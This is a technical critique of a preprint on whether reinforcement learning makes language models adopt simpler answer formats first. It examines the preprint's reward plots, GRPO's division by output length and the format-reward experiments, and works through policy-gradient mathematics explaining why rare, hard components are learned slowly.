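The rewards in their plots are hard to reconcile with this. In the comparison of the two penalties, the axis for mean reward runs from −8 to −4, but a model that always wrote an answer block and always got the answer wrong would earn −2. By the formula above, a mean of −4 means that at most 71% of outputs have an accepted format, even if every answer is wrong. A mean of −8 means that at most 14% do. If the plotted reward is the documented one, neither model had settled on the answer-only format, and the supposed high-reward shortcut would be a policy that still failed the format check at least 29% of the time. The run may have used a different reward, but then the plot can't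 be used as evidence about the permissive reward until someone finds out which reward the run used.

In the separate Qwen run, the reward axis extends from −6 to 2. Any mean above −2 requires some correct answers, and a mean of 2 requires at least half of the answers to be correct. If the curve spans the whole axis, the reward rose by 8 points, and format can account for at most 7 of them, so correctness would have improved during the run, contrary to Sanyal and colleagues' account. They support that account with the accuracy table, which compares models after strict and permissive training but doesn't track correctness before and after step 600. Separate curves for format and correctness would show directly whether correctness improved.

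The outputs also seem too long to be bare answers. The axis for mean length runs from 400 to 800 tokens in the comparison of the two penalties and from 100 to 500 in the separate run. In *Chain of Draft*, direct answers to GSM8K questions averaged about 1 token and answers with written reasoning about 200. An output of 400 tokens is long enough for a full solution, although a mean of 400 could also come from a mixture of very long and very short outputs.

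A limit on output length could also make length drop and reward jump at the same time. If a model reaches the limit before it writes its boxed answer and closing tag, it fails both checks and gets a reward of −9. Shorter outputs would then earn more because the model finishes them, whether or not it reasons less. Sanyal and colleagues' table of training settings doesn't include a maximum length, so it's unclear whether this happened.

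The run with the stronger penalty may have needed more time. The comparison covers about 250 steps, whereas the sudden change in the separate run came at around step 600. The penalty is also small next to the format reward. If 1% of a model's outputs have an accepted format at the start and $\beta = 0.3$, making that format nearly universal adds a penalty of about $0.3 \ln 100$, or 1.4 points, and raises the reward by almost 7. The stronger penalty would therefore slow the change, but the change would still increase the objective. With one run at each setting, chance could also explain part of the difference.

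Sanyal and colleagues present a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$ as similar to the unconstrained training of recent methods. But this is 100 times the value DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and DAPO's published settings have no KL penalty. Sanyal and colleagues use larger rewards than DeepSeek, which offsets only part of the difference.

It is unclear whether the plotted KL divergence is measured over whole outputs or averaged per token. Its axis ends at 0.10 for the two penalties and at 0.08 for the separate run. If these values describe whole outputs, the models barely changed. A model that ends up writing only answer blocks has a divergence of at least $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the share of such outputs before training. A divergence of 0.10 would then mean that at least 90% of outputs already had this format, so there was hardly a shortcut to discover. If the values are averages per token,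 they can add up to 40 over an output of 400 tokens, which would allow a very large change. The share of answer-only outputs before training would show which interpretation is closer to the truth.

### Does the training formula favor short answers?

When two kinds of output earn the same reward, a small bias in the training method can determine which one the model learns to produce. In related work on rewards, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) shows that short and long solutions are equally good when only accuracy is rewarded, and that a small bonus is enough to make one strictly better. A training formula that weights short outputs more heavily might have a similar effect without changing the reward.

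Standard GRPO contains such a weighting. Leaving out the clipping and the KL penalty, its update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid x,\,o_{i,<t})$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in output $i$ and $o_{i,t}$ is its token at position $t$. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified the division by $|o_i|$ as a source of bias. Among outputs with a positive advantage, each token of a short output gets a larger push than each token of a long one. Among outputs with a negative advantage, long outputs get a smaller penalty per token. The paper proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation.

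Sanyal and colleagues say they chose Dr. GRPO so that differences in length wouldn't distort their results, but the objective they print still divides by output length. If their code did the same, that division could have helped produce the effect they report.

Suppose an answer-only output of 100 tokens and a 400-token output that begins with a think block both have an advantage of 1. The opening tag largely determines which format the model will use. Dividing by output length gives the opening tag a push of 1/100 in the short output and 1/400 in the long one. If the model uses the two formats equally often, training raises the probability of the answer-only format faster, although both outputs earned the same reward. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so the two tags get equal pushes.

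This bias toward short outputs would be strongest early in training, when many outputs fail the format check and both accepted formats score above the group's mean. Once nearly all outputs have an accepted format, advantages depend mostly on correctness. If both formats are equally accurate, the average advantage within each is close to zero, so the pushes from right and wrong answers largely cancel. If the answer-only format is less accurate, its average advantage is negative, and the division strengthens the push away from it.

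In practice, the division has tended to make outputs longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a reward for correctness alone. Under standard GRPO, outputs kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a small Qwen3 model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its correct ones under GRPO's averaging. These experiments didn't offer a choice between two rewarded formats, so they don't rule out an early head start for the shorter one, but they make the division an unlikely explanation for a general collapse towards short outputs.

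The printed formula may also differ from the one Sanyal and colleagues ran. They list the loss type as "dr_grpo", which is also the name of an option in TRL, a widely used training library. According to *grpo trainer*, a page of the library's documentation, this option divides by a fixed maximum length, whereas the "grpo" option divides by the length of each output. Sanyal and colleagues don't name their library. If they used TRL with the listed setting, then probably only the printed formula is wrong and the length bias was absent from training.

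Code often differs from the published formula. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the opposite mismatch in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older policy-optimization algorithm. All five divided by output length, although the published PPO objective doesn't. Finding out whether the weighting contributed to the loss of think blocks would require the code that Sanyal and colleagues ran, or a pair of runs with and without the division.

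## Are easier formats learned first, even when harder ones pay more?

The free-choice experiment used a single reward for several formats, so it couldn't measure the order in which a model learns them. Sanyal and colleagues ran three more experiments with the same training setup but a separate reward for each of the three formats described earlier: easy (a boxed answer), medium (a box inside answer tags) and hard (a think block before the answer block). The formats are nested in two of these experiments and mutually exclusive in the third.

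### Nested formats with equal rewards

When all three formats carried the same reward, the easy format's reward curve levelled off within 200 to 300 steps. The medium format's curve began to rise steeply only as the easy curve was flattening, and the hard format's curve rose last. Sanyal and colleagues call this definitive evidence for their principle and compare the optimizer to a short-sighted agent that picks the lowest-hanging fruit first.

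The formats are also nested in the printed code, because the medium format's pattern accepts any text before the opening answer tag, including a think block. This nesting determines the ranking of the three curves, so only the delay between them can be a finding.

Some delay follows from arithmetic too. The success rate of the hard format is a product of three rates:

$$P(\text{hard}) = P(\text{easy}) \times P(\text{medium} \mid \text{easy}) \times P(\text{hard} \mid \text{medium})$$

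Suppose that all three factors start at 10% and rise at exactly the same pace. The model is then learning to write the box, the answer tags and the think block simultaneously, but the curves still separate:

| Each factor | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% |

By this arithmetic, the hard format is only at 12.5% when the easy one is at 50%, but the medium format is already at 90% when the easy one reaches 95%. Sanyal and colleagues report that the medium curve only starts to rise steeply at about that point, so the delay they found is longer than the arithmetic explains.

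Differences in how often the untrained model used each format could explain the rest. The nested experiments appear to have used the permissive prompt, which told the model to box its final answer but made thinking optional. If, for example, 60% of the untrained model's outputs had a box and 1% had answer tags around it, the box would have a large head start. Sanyal and colleagues don't report the actual rates.

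The hard format is also strict about spacing. As printed, its pattern requires the output to open with a think tag and the closing think tag to come directly before the opening answer tag. A response that thinks first but puts a line break between the two blocks counts as medium. If a model regularly produced that line break, its hard-format curve would stay flat until it stopped, so part of the delay between medium and hard might come from learning the spacing rather than learning to reason first. This would not apply if the code removed such whitespace before checking the format.

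Sanyal and colleagues also give two accounts of how the experiment ended. They write in the introduction that the models never learned the hard format, but in the results section that its curve climbed last. The results section is probably more reliable because it describes the curves in detail. If it is right, the models did eventually learn the hard format, so the experiment bears only on the claim about learning order.

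A fairer test of the order would reward the box, the answer tags and the think block independently, so that a think block would earn a reward even without a box and any of the three could be learned first. If the model still learned the box first, without having produced it more often than the others at the start, the result would be evidence about the optimizer.

### Nested formats with rewards of 1, 2 and 4

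Sanyal and colleagues next tried to change the order in which the models learned the formats by rewarding the easy one with 1, the medium one with 2 and the hard one with 4. They reasoned that even a short-sighted reward maximizer should move toward the largest reward. The models still learned the easy format first. They made little progress on the other two for the first 150 to 200 steps, then improved on both almost together.

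They take this as a sign of how weakly the optimizer responds to incentives, because the hard format was worth four times as much as the easy one. But the formulas they print also subtract 4 points for each format that an output fails to satisfy. Learning depends on the reward gap, the difference between a component's reward when it is satisfied and when it is not.

| Formats satisfied | Easy reward | Medium reward | Hard reward | Total |
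|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | −4 | −4 | −12 |
| Easy only | 1 | −4 | −4 | −7 |
| Easy and medium | 1 | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| All three | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Adding a box raises the total by 5 points, adding answer tags by another 6, and adding the think block by another 8. The reward gap for the hard format is therefore 1.6 times the gap for the easy one. For it to be four times as large, the hard format would have needed a reward of 16.

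Comparing whole outputs gives a larger ratio. An output that satisfies all three formats earns 19 points more than one that satisfies none, while an output with only a box earns 5 more, a ratio of 3.8. But this ratio was already 3 in the equal-reward experiment, because an output that satisfied all three formats collected three rewards there too. The new rewards increased it by only about a quarter, so the experiment was a much weaker test of incentives than one would expect from rewards of 1, 2 and 4.

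One sentence in the preprint's appendix defines the total reward as the sum of the rewards for all satisfied formats, which could mean that failed formats carry no penalty. In that case, the gaps would be 1, 2 and 4, and the incentive would be as steep as Sanyal and colleagues claim. However, the formulas for the individual formats all include the penalty.

It is also unclear whether these runs rewarded correct answers. Sanyal and colleagues say all their experiments combine a correctness reward with format rewards, but their definition of the total reward for the nested experiments includes only formats. This matters because the correctness check reads the answer from the box, and a correct answer earns 8 points more than a wrong or unreadable one. If these runs did reward correctness, a model whose boxed answers are right 80% of the time would gain an average of 6.4 points for correctness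 by writing a box, on top of the 5 points for format. The box would then be worth 11.4 points and the think block 8. The box was meant to be the easy format with a lower reward, but it would have the largest reward gap of the three formats whenever more than 37.5% of boxed answers were right. A model that learned it first would then be learning the most highly rewarded format first.

A policy can learn an easy format first even when the hard format's reward is truly larger. In a simplified mathematical setting, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a rare output with the highest reward can keep losing probability until an output with a mediocre reward has almost taken over. This can happen even if the mediocre output isn't simple, so an easy format with a lower reward might be learned first without any preference for simplicity.

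With equal rewards, the models learned the medium format before the hard one, but with unequal rewards they learned the two together. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that the gradient from the hard reward also helped the models learn the medium format, which is similar. Nesting is enough to explain this, since every new hard output also counts as a medium one. More interestingly, the models apparently skipped the stage of writing answer tags without a think block, which suggests that the order responds to rewards at least a little. However, the preprint plots only three runs of this experiment, so the difference could be due to chance.

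Sanyal and colleagues write in their abstract that the collapse to the simpler format persists even when the full format has up to four times the reward weight. Their description of this experiment doesn't fit that summary, because the hard format's curve rose after a delay of at most a few hundred steps. The delayed rise is evidence for the order claim, with the reservations above, and against the sacrifice claim.

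The preprint's introduction also mentions an overwhelming incentive that reverses the order, but the preprint contains no such run. The only unequal format rewards it tests are 1, 2 and 4. A reversal is impossible with nested formats, where an overwhelming incentive could at most make the three curves rise together. Testing for a reversal would require formats that an output can satisfy separately.

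### Exclusive formats with equal rewards

Sanyal and colleagues recognized a weakness in their nested design. A model might learn the box first because the other two formats build on it. They therefore rewrote the rules so that no output could satisfy more than one format, and gave each format the same reward. They report that the policy converged on the easy format in every run, across all models and algorithms. The curves for the medium and hard formats stayed flat at their initial negative values throughout training.

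The preprint doesn't list the starting rates, but we can estimate two of them from those flat curves. The three formats are mutually exclusive, so if the easy format ended near 100%, the medium and hard formats must have ended near 0%. Their curves never fell, so they must also have started near 0%.

The models almost never wrote two of the three formats, either at the start or later. Sanyal and colleagues observe that training never explored the rewards for those formats, but they treat this as part of the optimizer's preference. A simpler explanation is that an output has to appear among the samples before policy optimization can make it more probable, so the experiment is a poor test of which format the optimizer prefers.

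A near-zero start for the hard format is surprising, because these runs used the strict prompt, which asks for a think block and then a boxed answer inside answer tags. The printed patterns suggest a reason. If the code applied them exactly and let them run across several lines, it would have classified outputs as follows:

| Output | Format it matches |
|---|---|
| A written solution that ends with a box | Easy |
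| A think block, then a box without answer tags | Easy |
| A think block, then an answer block with its closing tag missing after the box | Easy |
| An answer block with some text before the box | Medium |
| A think block, then directly an answer block with some text before the box | Hard |
| The same two blocks with a line break between them | None |
| A think block, then an answer block that contains only the box | None |

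The last two rows are natural ways to obey the prompt, but neither earns a format reward. A full stop after the box also breaks all three patterns. A model that usually writes a line break between the blocks could earn a format reward by removing the line break, or by stopping right after the box and omitting the closing answer tag. The second change would count as choosing the easy format, even though the think block would still be there.

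In this experiment, an "easy" format is one that requires fewer tags or less exact placement of tags. A response in an easy format can still contain a lot of reasoning, such as a page of algebra before the box. To find out whether the models reasoned less, one would have to measure the length and content of their outputs.

The experiment rewards the formats equally, so it could support the claim that easier formats are learned first when rewards are equal, but it doesn't test whether they are still learned first when a harder format earns more reward. If correct answers also earned a reward, the total rewards would be equal only if answers were equally accurate in each format.

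It is not entirely clear what the plots for this experiment show. In the main text, Sanyal and colleagues set the reward for an unmatched format to 0, but they also describe negative values, which that reward can't produce, so the 4-point penalty probably applied here too. The plots also have the caption from the experiment with rewards of 1, 2 and 4, presumably by mistake.

Sanyal and colleagues show three runs, far fewer than the phrase "all models and algorithms" suggests. Testing each of the four models named above with each of the three algorithms in all three format experiments would take 36 runs, but the compute for the whole project covered only about 27 typical runs. Unless these runs were much shorter than usual, they must have tested only some of the combinations.

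### Starting rates and repeated runs

The easiest missing control to add is the initial success rate of each format, which would take only a few hundred samples per model to measure. If the easy format started at 40% and the others near zero, it would be unsurprising that the easy one became dominant. An easy format that started out rarer than the hard one and still overtook it would be much better evidence for a preference for simplicity, provided the expected rewards were equal.

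Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, ran experiments in which these starting shares were known. They pretrained small language models from scratch on sets of mathematical problems whose solutions have recognizable styles. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in code, each with its own conventions, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. They then trained the models on GSM8K questions, mostly with PPO, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of style. The models still converged quickly on a single style.

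Models did not always converge on the style they used most at the start. One model with 150 million parameters initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the style of OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in the style of TinyGSM, but switched to mostly TinyGSM within one pass over the training questions. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, from four passes to eight. The new model started with similar shares, but it converged on OpenMathInstruct1 even though its TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, and its overall accuracy dropped. A model with 1 billion parameters came to favor ordinary language, the style it had used least at the start.

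Experiments therefore need to control for starting rates, but those rates alone don't determine which style wins. In most of these runs, the style that won had been the most accurate before reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the smaller models rely on simple, predictable code because they can't solve the problems as well in ordinary language, while the larger model can. On this view, a simple style wins when it earns more reward for that model. Because the styles differed in accuracy, these runs can't show what an optimizer does when rewards are equal.

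Repeated runs with different random seeds would help most with the timing of the nested curves. For the exclusive experiment, the starting rates matter more than the number of runs. If all three formats began equally common and chance alone picked the winner, three independent runs would all end on the easy format one time in 27, so that result would be mildly informative. If the easy format is the only one the model writes at the start, it would have the same head start in every run, even if there were a hundred.

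### Starting from a model that already knows the hard format

A stronger control is a warm start, which makes the hard format common before reinforcement learning begins. One could fine-tune a model on examples of all three exclusive formats until it writes each about a third of the time, check that the formats are equally accurate, and then train it with equal rewards. If the easy format won in nearly every run, the claim that it wins ties would have good support. If the winner varied from run to run, the outcome would be due to chance. If the hard format usually won, the claim would be wrong for that model.

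The same approach could test the sacrifice claim. The model would start by producing the hard format 90% of the time, and that format would receive the largest reward of the mutually exclusive formats. If the model kept using it, that would show that the optimizer can retain a hard format with a higher reward once the model can write it. If the model repeatedly moved to the easy format and stayed there, at a lower total reward, that would be evidence for the sacrifice claim. The main problem with the original experiments is that their results depend on whether the model ever discovers the hard format, and this test would probably avoid that.

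The closest existing experiment is by Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ARM*, a project on models that adjust how much they reason to the difficulty of the question. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 10,800 questions, each with solutions in four formats: a direct answer, a short chain of reasoning, code, and a long chain of reasoning. This warm start was necessary because, in preliminary tests, models without it mixed up the formats, for example by writing a short chain of reasoning between the tags meant for a long one.

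Wu and colleagues then trained the models with ordinary GRPO and a reward for correct answers only. Long reasoning gradually took over and the three shorter formats declined. To keep the shorter formats in use, they had to increase the reward for formats that were rare among the sampled answers and phase out this increase during training.

They attribute the takeover to the higher accuracy of long reasoning. The optimizer moved towards the longest and most elaborate option because the models could already write it and it earned more. If optimizers are always pulled towards the easiest format, the pull must be weak enough for that difference in accuracy to overcome it.

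Sanyal and colleagues note that their largest models had 12 billion parameters, and that all three formats might be trivial for much larger models, which could change the order in which they are learned. They also acknowledge that they tested only reasoning tasks with checkable answers, leaving open what the simplest path would be in creative writing or summarization. They focused on format rewards because these are easy to control and plot, and they use a format's complexity as a stand-in for effort in general. They extend the principle to the whole reward, including correctness, but none of the three experiments compares when a model learns a format with when it learns to answer correctly.

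## Why would a policy-gradient method learn an easy part first?

Policy optimization learns a reward component by comparing outputs that satisfy it with outputs that don't. If almost every output fails the component, there is little to compare, so the policy learns it slowly even if the reward for it is large. This alone can cause the policy to learn easy components before hard ones, without any bias toward simplicity in the algorithm. A small mathematical model shows how strong the effect is.

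### Two components with different starting rates

Suppose that an output satisfies component $k$ with probability $p_k$, and that one adjustable number $z_k$ sets this probability:

$$p_k = \mathrm{sigmoid}(z_k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_k}}$$

At $z_k = 0$ the probability of success is 50%, and each increase of 1 in $z_k$ multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This model treats a whole output as a single choice. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) justifies the same simplification for language models by arguing that the reward usually arrives only after the response is complete.

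Let $w_k$ be the reward gap. Apart from a constant, the component adds $w_k p_k$ to the expected reward. Gradient ascent on the expected reward then gives

$$\frac{dz_k}{dt} = w_k\,p_k(1-p_k), \qquad \frac{dp_k}{dt} = w_k\,p_k^2(1-p_k)^2$$

The factor $p_k(1-p_k)$ enters the second equation twice. Rare successes produce a weak gradient, and a given change in $z_k$ barely moves a probability close to zero. At $p_k = 10\%$ the success rate rises at a speed of $0.0081w$, about 83 times faster than the $0.000098w$ at $p_k = 1\%$.

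Integrating the equation gives the time a component needs to reach 50%. If $o$ stands for the odds against success at the start, $(1-p_0)/p_0$, then

$$T = \frac{1}{w}\left(o + 2\ln o - \frac{1}{o}\right)$$

Starting from 10%, the odds are 9 to 1 and the time is $13.3/w$. Starting from 1%, they are 99 to 1 and the time is $108.2/w$. The unit of time depends on the learning rate, so only the ratio matters, and it is 8.1. The rarer component needs more than eight times the reward gap of the common one to reach 50% first. Four times the gap is not enough:

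| Time | Common component, gap 1 | Rare component, gap 1 | Rare component, gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 13.3 | 50% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 27.0 | 90% | 1.4% | 50% |
| 54.1 | 97% | 2.1% | 99% |
| 108.2 | 98.9% | 50% | 99.7% |

When the gaps are equal, the policy has nearly learned the common component before the rare one visibly changes. Both gradients act throughout, but a plot of these numbers would look as if the policy learned the components one after the other, much like the curves from the nested format experiments.

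With a gap of 4, the rare component reaches 50% after the common one, but it overtakes the common one at about 93% and reaches 99% in less than half the time. Which component is learned first therefore depends on the threshold. If "learned" means reaching 90%, the rare component needs 4.6 times the common one's gap to come first, instead of 8.1 times.

For very rare components, $T$ is close to $1/(w p_0)$, so it depends roughly on the reward gap multiplied by the initial success rate. If the easier component starts at a 10% success rate, a harder one with four times the reward gap reaches 50% first if it starts above about 2.2%.

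### What the calculation assumes

Each component has its own $z$, so learning one neither helps nor harms the other. But in a language model, the same parameters produce both the tags and the algebra.

The calculation also uses the same starting success rate for every prompt. An average of 1% could instead mean 10% on a tenth of the prompts and zero on the rest. The success rate on the first group would then rise early, as fast as it does for the common component, and the overall rate would stall at 10%.

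GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't affect the order in which the components are learned in this model, at least for large groups of answers to a single prompt. It divides the gradients of both components by the same number, which speeds up or slows down the whole run. Normalizing each component separately could change the order, because each would have its own divisor.

A KL penalty of strength $\beta$ changes the equation to

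$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\bigl[\,w - \beta\,(z - z_0)\,\bigr]$$

where $z_0$ is the starting value. To get from 1% to 50%, $z$ has to rise by 4.6, so the component never gets there unless $w$ is more than $4.6\beta$. From 10% the condition is only $2.2\beta$. The penalty thus adds to the disadvantage of the rare component, but at DeepSeek's setting of 0.001 the effect is negligible.

The equations use exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples. If 1% of answers satisfy a component, the chance that a group of five contains at least one such answer is only 4.9%. If 10% do, the chance is 41%. In the other groups, every answer fails the component, so that component contributes nothing to the advantages.

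If the algorithm omits the division by the standard deviation, the sampled updates still point in the direction of the exact gradient when averaged over enough groups. Sampling mainly makes progress on the rare component erratic, but it can prevent the model from learning extremely rare behaviors at all. A format that the model writes once in a million outputs would appear in about one of every 200,000 groups of five outputs. The equation gives a finite learning time for that format, but most training runs would end before the model had produced a single example.

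### Vanishing gradients

The quantity $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, so the two-component model is a special case of the result by Razin and colleagues that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when its rewards barely vary. Their theorem covers any network that turns scores into token probabilities with the usual softmax function. It says that the length of the gradient is at most

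$$6\,L\,\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$$

where STD is the standard deviation of the reward for that prompt, $L$ is the output length and $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the network's scores are to its parameters. Since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, the bound also applies to each component on its own, provided its reward is scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A prompt can have a large gradient from format and almost none from correctness.

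Policy-gradient methods can struggle to learn the right answer even when they don't have to sample it. Razin and colleagues showed this with classification tasks that had so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained networks to spread their probability over several labels for each example, then rewarded a single label with 1 and all others with −1. For some examples, the rewarded label was one the network had learned to avoid. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, though it had no trouble with the others. Supervised training on the right labels quickly solved both kinds.

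For a simplified linear setting, they also proved how far apart the two methods are. Reinforcement learning needs a time of at least the order of $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$, and supervised learning only the order of $\ln(1/\mathrm{STD})$. The two-component model shows the same gap. Supervised training presents the right output every time and doesn't have to wait for the model to produce it, which removes one factor of $p$:

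$$\frac{dz}{dt} = w\,(1-p)$$

Under this rule, the time to reach 50% is $3.1/w$ from a start of 10% and $5.6/w$ from 1%. The rare component takes only 1.8 times as long as the common one, compared with 8.1 times under the policy gradient, so with four times the weight it would easily reach 50% first. Most of the delay in the model therefore occurs because the policy gradient learns only from outputs that the policy already produces.

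Common adjustments to the optimizer don't solve this. Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts with almost no reward variation still contribute almost nothing compared with the rest. Razin and colleagues also tried higher learning rates, different sampling temperatures and a bonus for varied outputs, but none of these raised the training reward above what the default settings achieved. A short phase of supervised training beforehand did raise it. On one question-answering dataset, supervised training on 1% of the examples for 40% of the usual steps was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after the full supervised phase. These experiments used small, older language models (GPT-2 and T5-base), but the theorem doesn't depend on model size.

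### When learning one part harms another

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, dropped the assumption that the components are independent. In their smallest example, a policy faces two situations and chooses between two actions. Action 1 is right in situation 1 and action 2 is right in situation 2. The policy has one parameter for each situation and a shared parameter that favors action 1 in both. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the success rates in the two situations, and $g_k$ stands for $J_k(1-J_k)$, gradient ascent on the sum of the two rates gives

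$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2g_1^2 - g_1 g_2$$

and the same equation with the subscripts swapped for $J_2$. The first term is the law from the two-component model with a reward gap of 2. The second is the damage done through the shared parameter, because each situation pulls it in the opposite direction.

Suppose again that the success rates start at 1% and 10%. For the rare component, the first term is about 0.0002 and the second about 0.0009, so its success rate falls. By the time the common component reaches 90%, the rare one has dropped to about 0.12% and is still falling. Without interference, it would have risen to 1.4% by then. This drop is hard to reverse, because a lower success rate means fewer successful outputs to learn from.

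Schaul and colleagues call this combination ray interference, after the ray-like shape of their plot. It requires both a conflict between components and training on the policy's own outputs. Learning one component no longer lowers performance on the other if the two situations have separate parameters, and supervised training eliminates the long plateaus even though the conflict remains. In simulations that started from low success rates, 20% of the runs that learned from their own outputs hit a plateau where the rate of progress fell to 0.00001 or less. With eight components, most learning curves were staircases, with one component learned per step and each plateau exponentially longer than the one before.

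It's less clear how often this happens with the components of a language-model reward. The conflict in the example is built in, because the right action in one situation is wrong in the other. Format and correctness usually apply to the same output, and a model can satisfy both. A length penalty and correctness seem more likely to conflict, because shortening the reasoning can make answers worse. Schaul and colleagues measure interference by the cosine of the angle between two components' gradients, which is negative when the components conflict. They also note that components can help each other and that many successful reinforcement-learning systems show no plateaus.

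### When easy problems help with hard ones

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a case in which sharing parameters helps. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are rewards a program can check. In the task, a small transformer receives a starting state and a list of $L$ operations, and it earns a reward only if it reaches the right final state. It can already carry out a single operation but has to learn which one to apply at each step.

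They show that, under certain conditions, the learning signal from problems of length $L$ is proportional to

$$\Delta^L (1-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is roughly the probability advantage of the right next step over an unrelated one. If $\Delta$ is 0.9, a problem with 5 steps gives about 68 times as much signal as one with 45 steps. Short problems are therefore learned first, and the reason is again the initial success rate, since a long chain rarely succeeds while its individual steps are unreliable. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RL Perceptron*, likewise found delayed learning under sparse rewards in a different model that they could solve exactly. In one of their examples, a simple network has to make 12 binary choices correctly to earn anything, which pure guessing achieves once in 4,096 attempts.

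In Huang and colleagues' task, training on short problems also raises $\Delta$ for long ones. If the next length is only a few times greater, those problems start to provide a useful signal while the shorter ones are still improving, so progress is smooth. If the jump is too large, the short problems are almost fully solved and provide little signal before the policy begins to solve the longer ones. Performance then plateaus for a long time before rising suddenly.

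Huang and colleagues tested this by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to multiply two numbers with $N$ digits each. Trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, the model exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps. Trained only on five-digit numbers, it stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. When the training set mixed closely spaced digit lengths, accuracy on each harder length began to rise quickly soon after accuracy on the previous length had improved substantially. With widely spaced lengths, accuracy on the next length stayed flat for a long time, and accuracy on the hardest stayed at zero. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found a similar benefit on a graph-search task, where adding easier examples let a model learn problems it could not solve at the start.

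These results concern problems of mixed difficulty under one correctness reward. They would carry over to reward components only if the easy component taught something that the hard one needs. Five-digit multiplication uses the same steps as four-digit multiplication, but writing answer tags doesn't teach a model arithmetic. The clearest exception is a correctness check that can read only answers in the right format. Correct answers are then rewarded only when they are formatted properly, so learning the format first strengthens the correctness signal.

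### When the options exclude each other

All of the cases so far allow a model to learn both parts. The mathematics changes when each output can take only one of several formats. In the standard softmax policy, every option $a$ has its own number $\theta_a$, and a higher number makes the option more probable. The exact policy gradient changes it at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_a}{dt} = p_a\,(r_a - \bar r)$$

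where $r_a$ is the option's reward and $\bar r$ is the policy's current mean reward.

Suppose format A starts at 10% of outputs and format B at 1%, each receives a reward of 1, and the remaining 89% of outputs receive 0. The number for format A initially rises ten times as fast as the number for format B. By the time 99% of outputs earn the reward, format B has fallen from 1% to 0.4% of outputs, and format A has gone from 10 to about 260 times as common as format B. Simplicity does not appear in the equations, so a hard format that started at 10% would crowd out an easy one that started at 1% in the same way.

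If the reward for format B is 4 instead of 1, the first updates still favor format A. The initial mean reward is 0.14, so the number for format A rises at a rate of 0.086 and the number for format B at 0.039. As format A becomes dominant, however, the mean reward approaches 1, and eventually only format B's reward is above the mean. The exact gradient then favors only format B. In this model, the policy can therefore learn the easier format first without permanently giving up the higher-reward one.

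*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) examines how algorithms behave when they have to rely on sampled actions instead of exact gradients. The plain softmax policy gradient still converges to the best action, but slowly. The natural policy gradient is faster, but sometimes settles permanently on a worse action. When it draws a rare action, it compensates with a very large update, so drawing that action several times in a row by chance can make it dominant.

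Mei and colleagues explain the difference with the committal rate, which measures how quickly a policy rules out other actions when it keeps drawing the same one. Suppose the total probability of the other actions shrinks to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of never drawing any of them is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which tends to zero, so the policy will eventually try something else. If the probability halves at each step instead, the chance is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 and so on, which levels off at about 29%, so the policy may never try a better action. They prove that any method that commits too quickly to worse actions isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

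They note that popular algorithms such as PPO build on the natural policy gradient, which would help explain why results vary so much between random seeds. The proofs don't apply directly to GRPO, though. They assume every action earns a positive reward, so sampling an action makes it more probable unless the algorithm subtracts a baseline. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a streak of identical outputs can't reinforce itself in the way the proofs describe.

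### A drift towards the more common option

When two options cover all outputs and earn the same reward, the exact gradient is zero because neither option beats the mean. The policy should therefore keep its starting mixture, apart from random fluctuations. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a two-armed bandit, a problem in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses between two actions, here with the same average reward. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, showed no tendency towards either action, but GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start.

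Oertell and colleagues found related behavior when they trained the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with random rewards. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true policy gradient more closely, left the model's accuracy roughly unchanged, as they should when the reward contains no information. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, and GRPO improved accuracy with one random seed and reduced it with another. Oertell and colleagues attribute these changes to shortcuts in PPO and GRPO, such as clipping and normalization.

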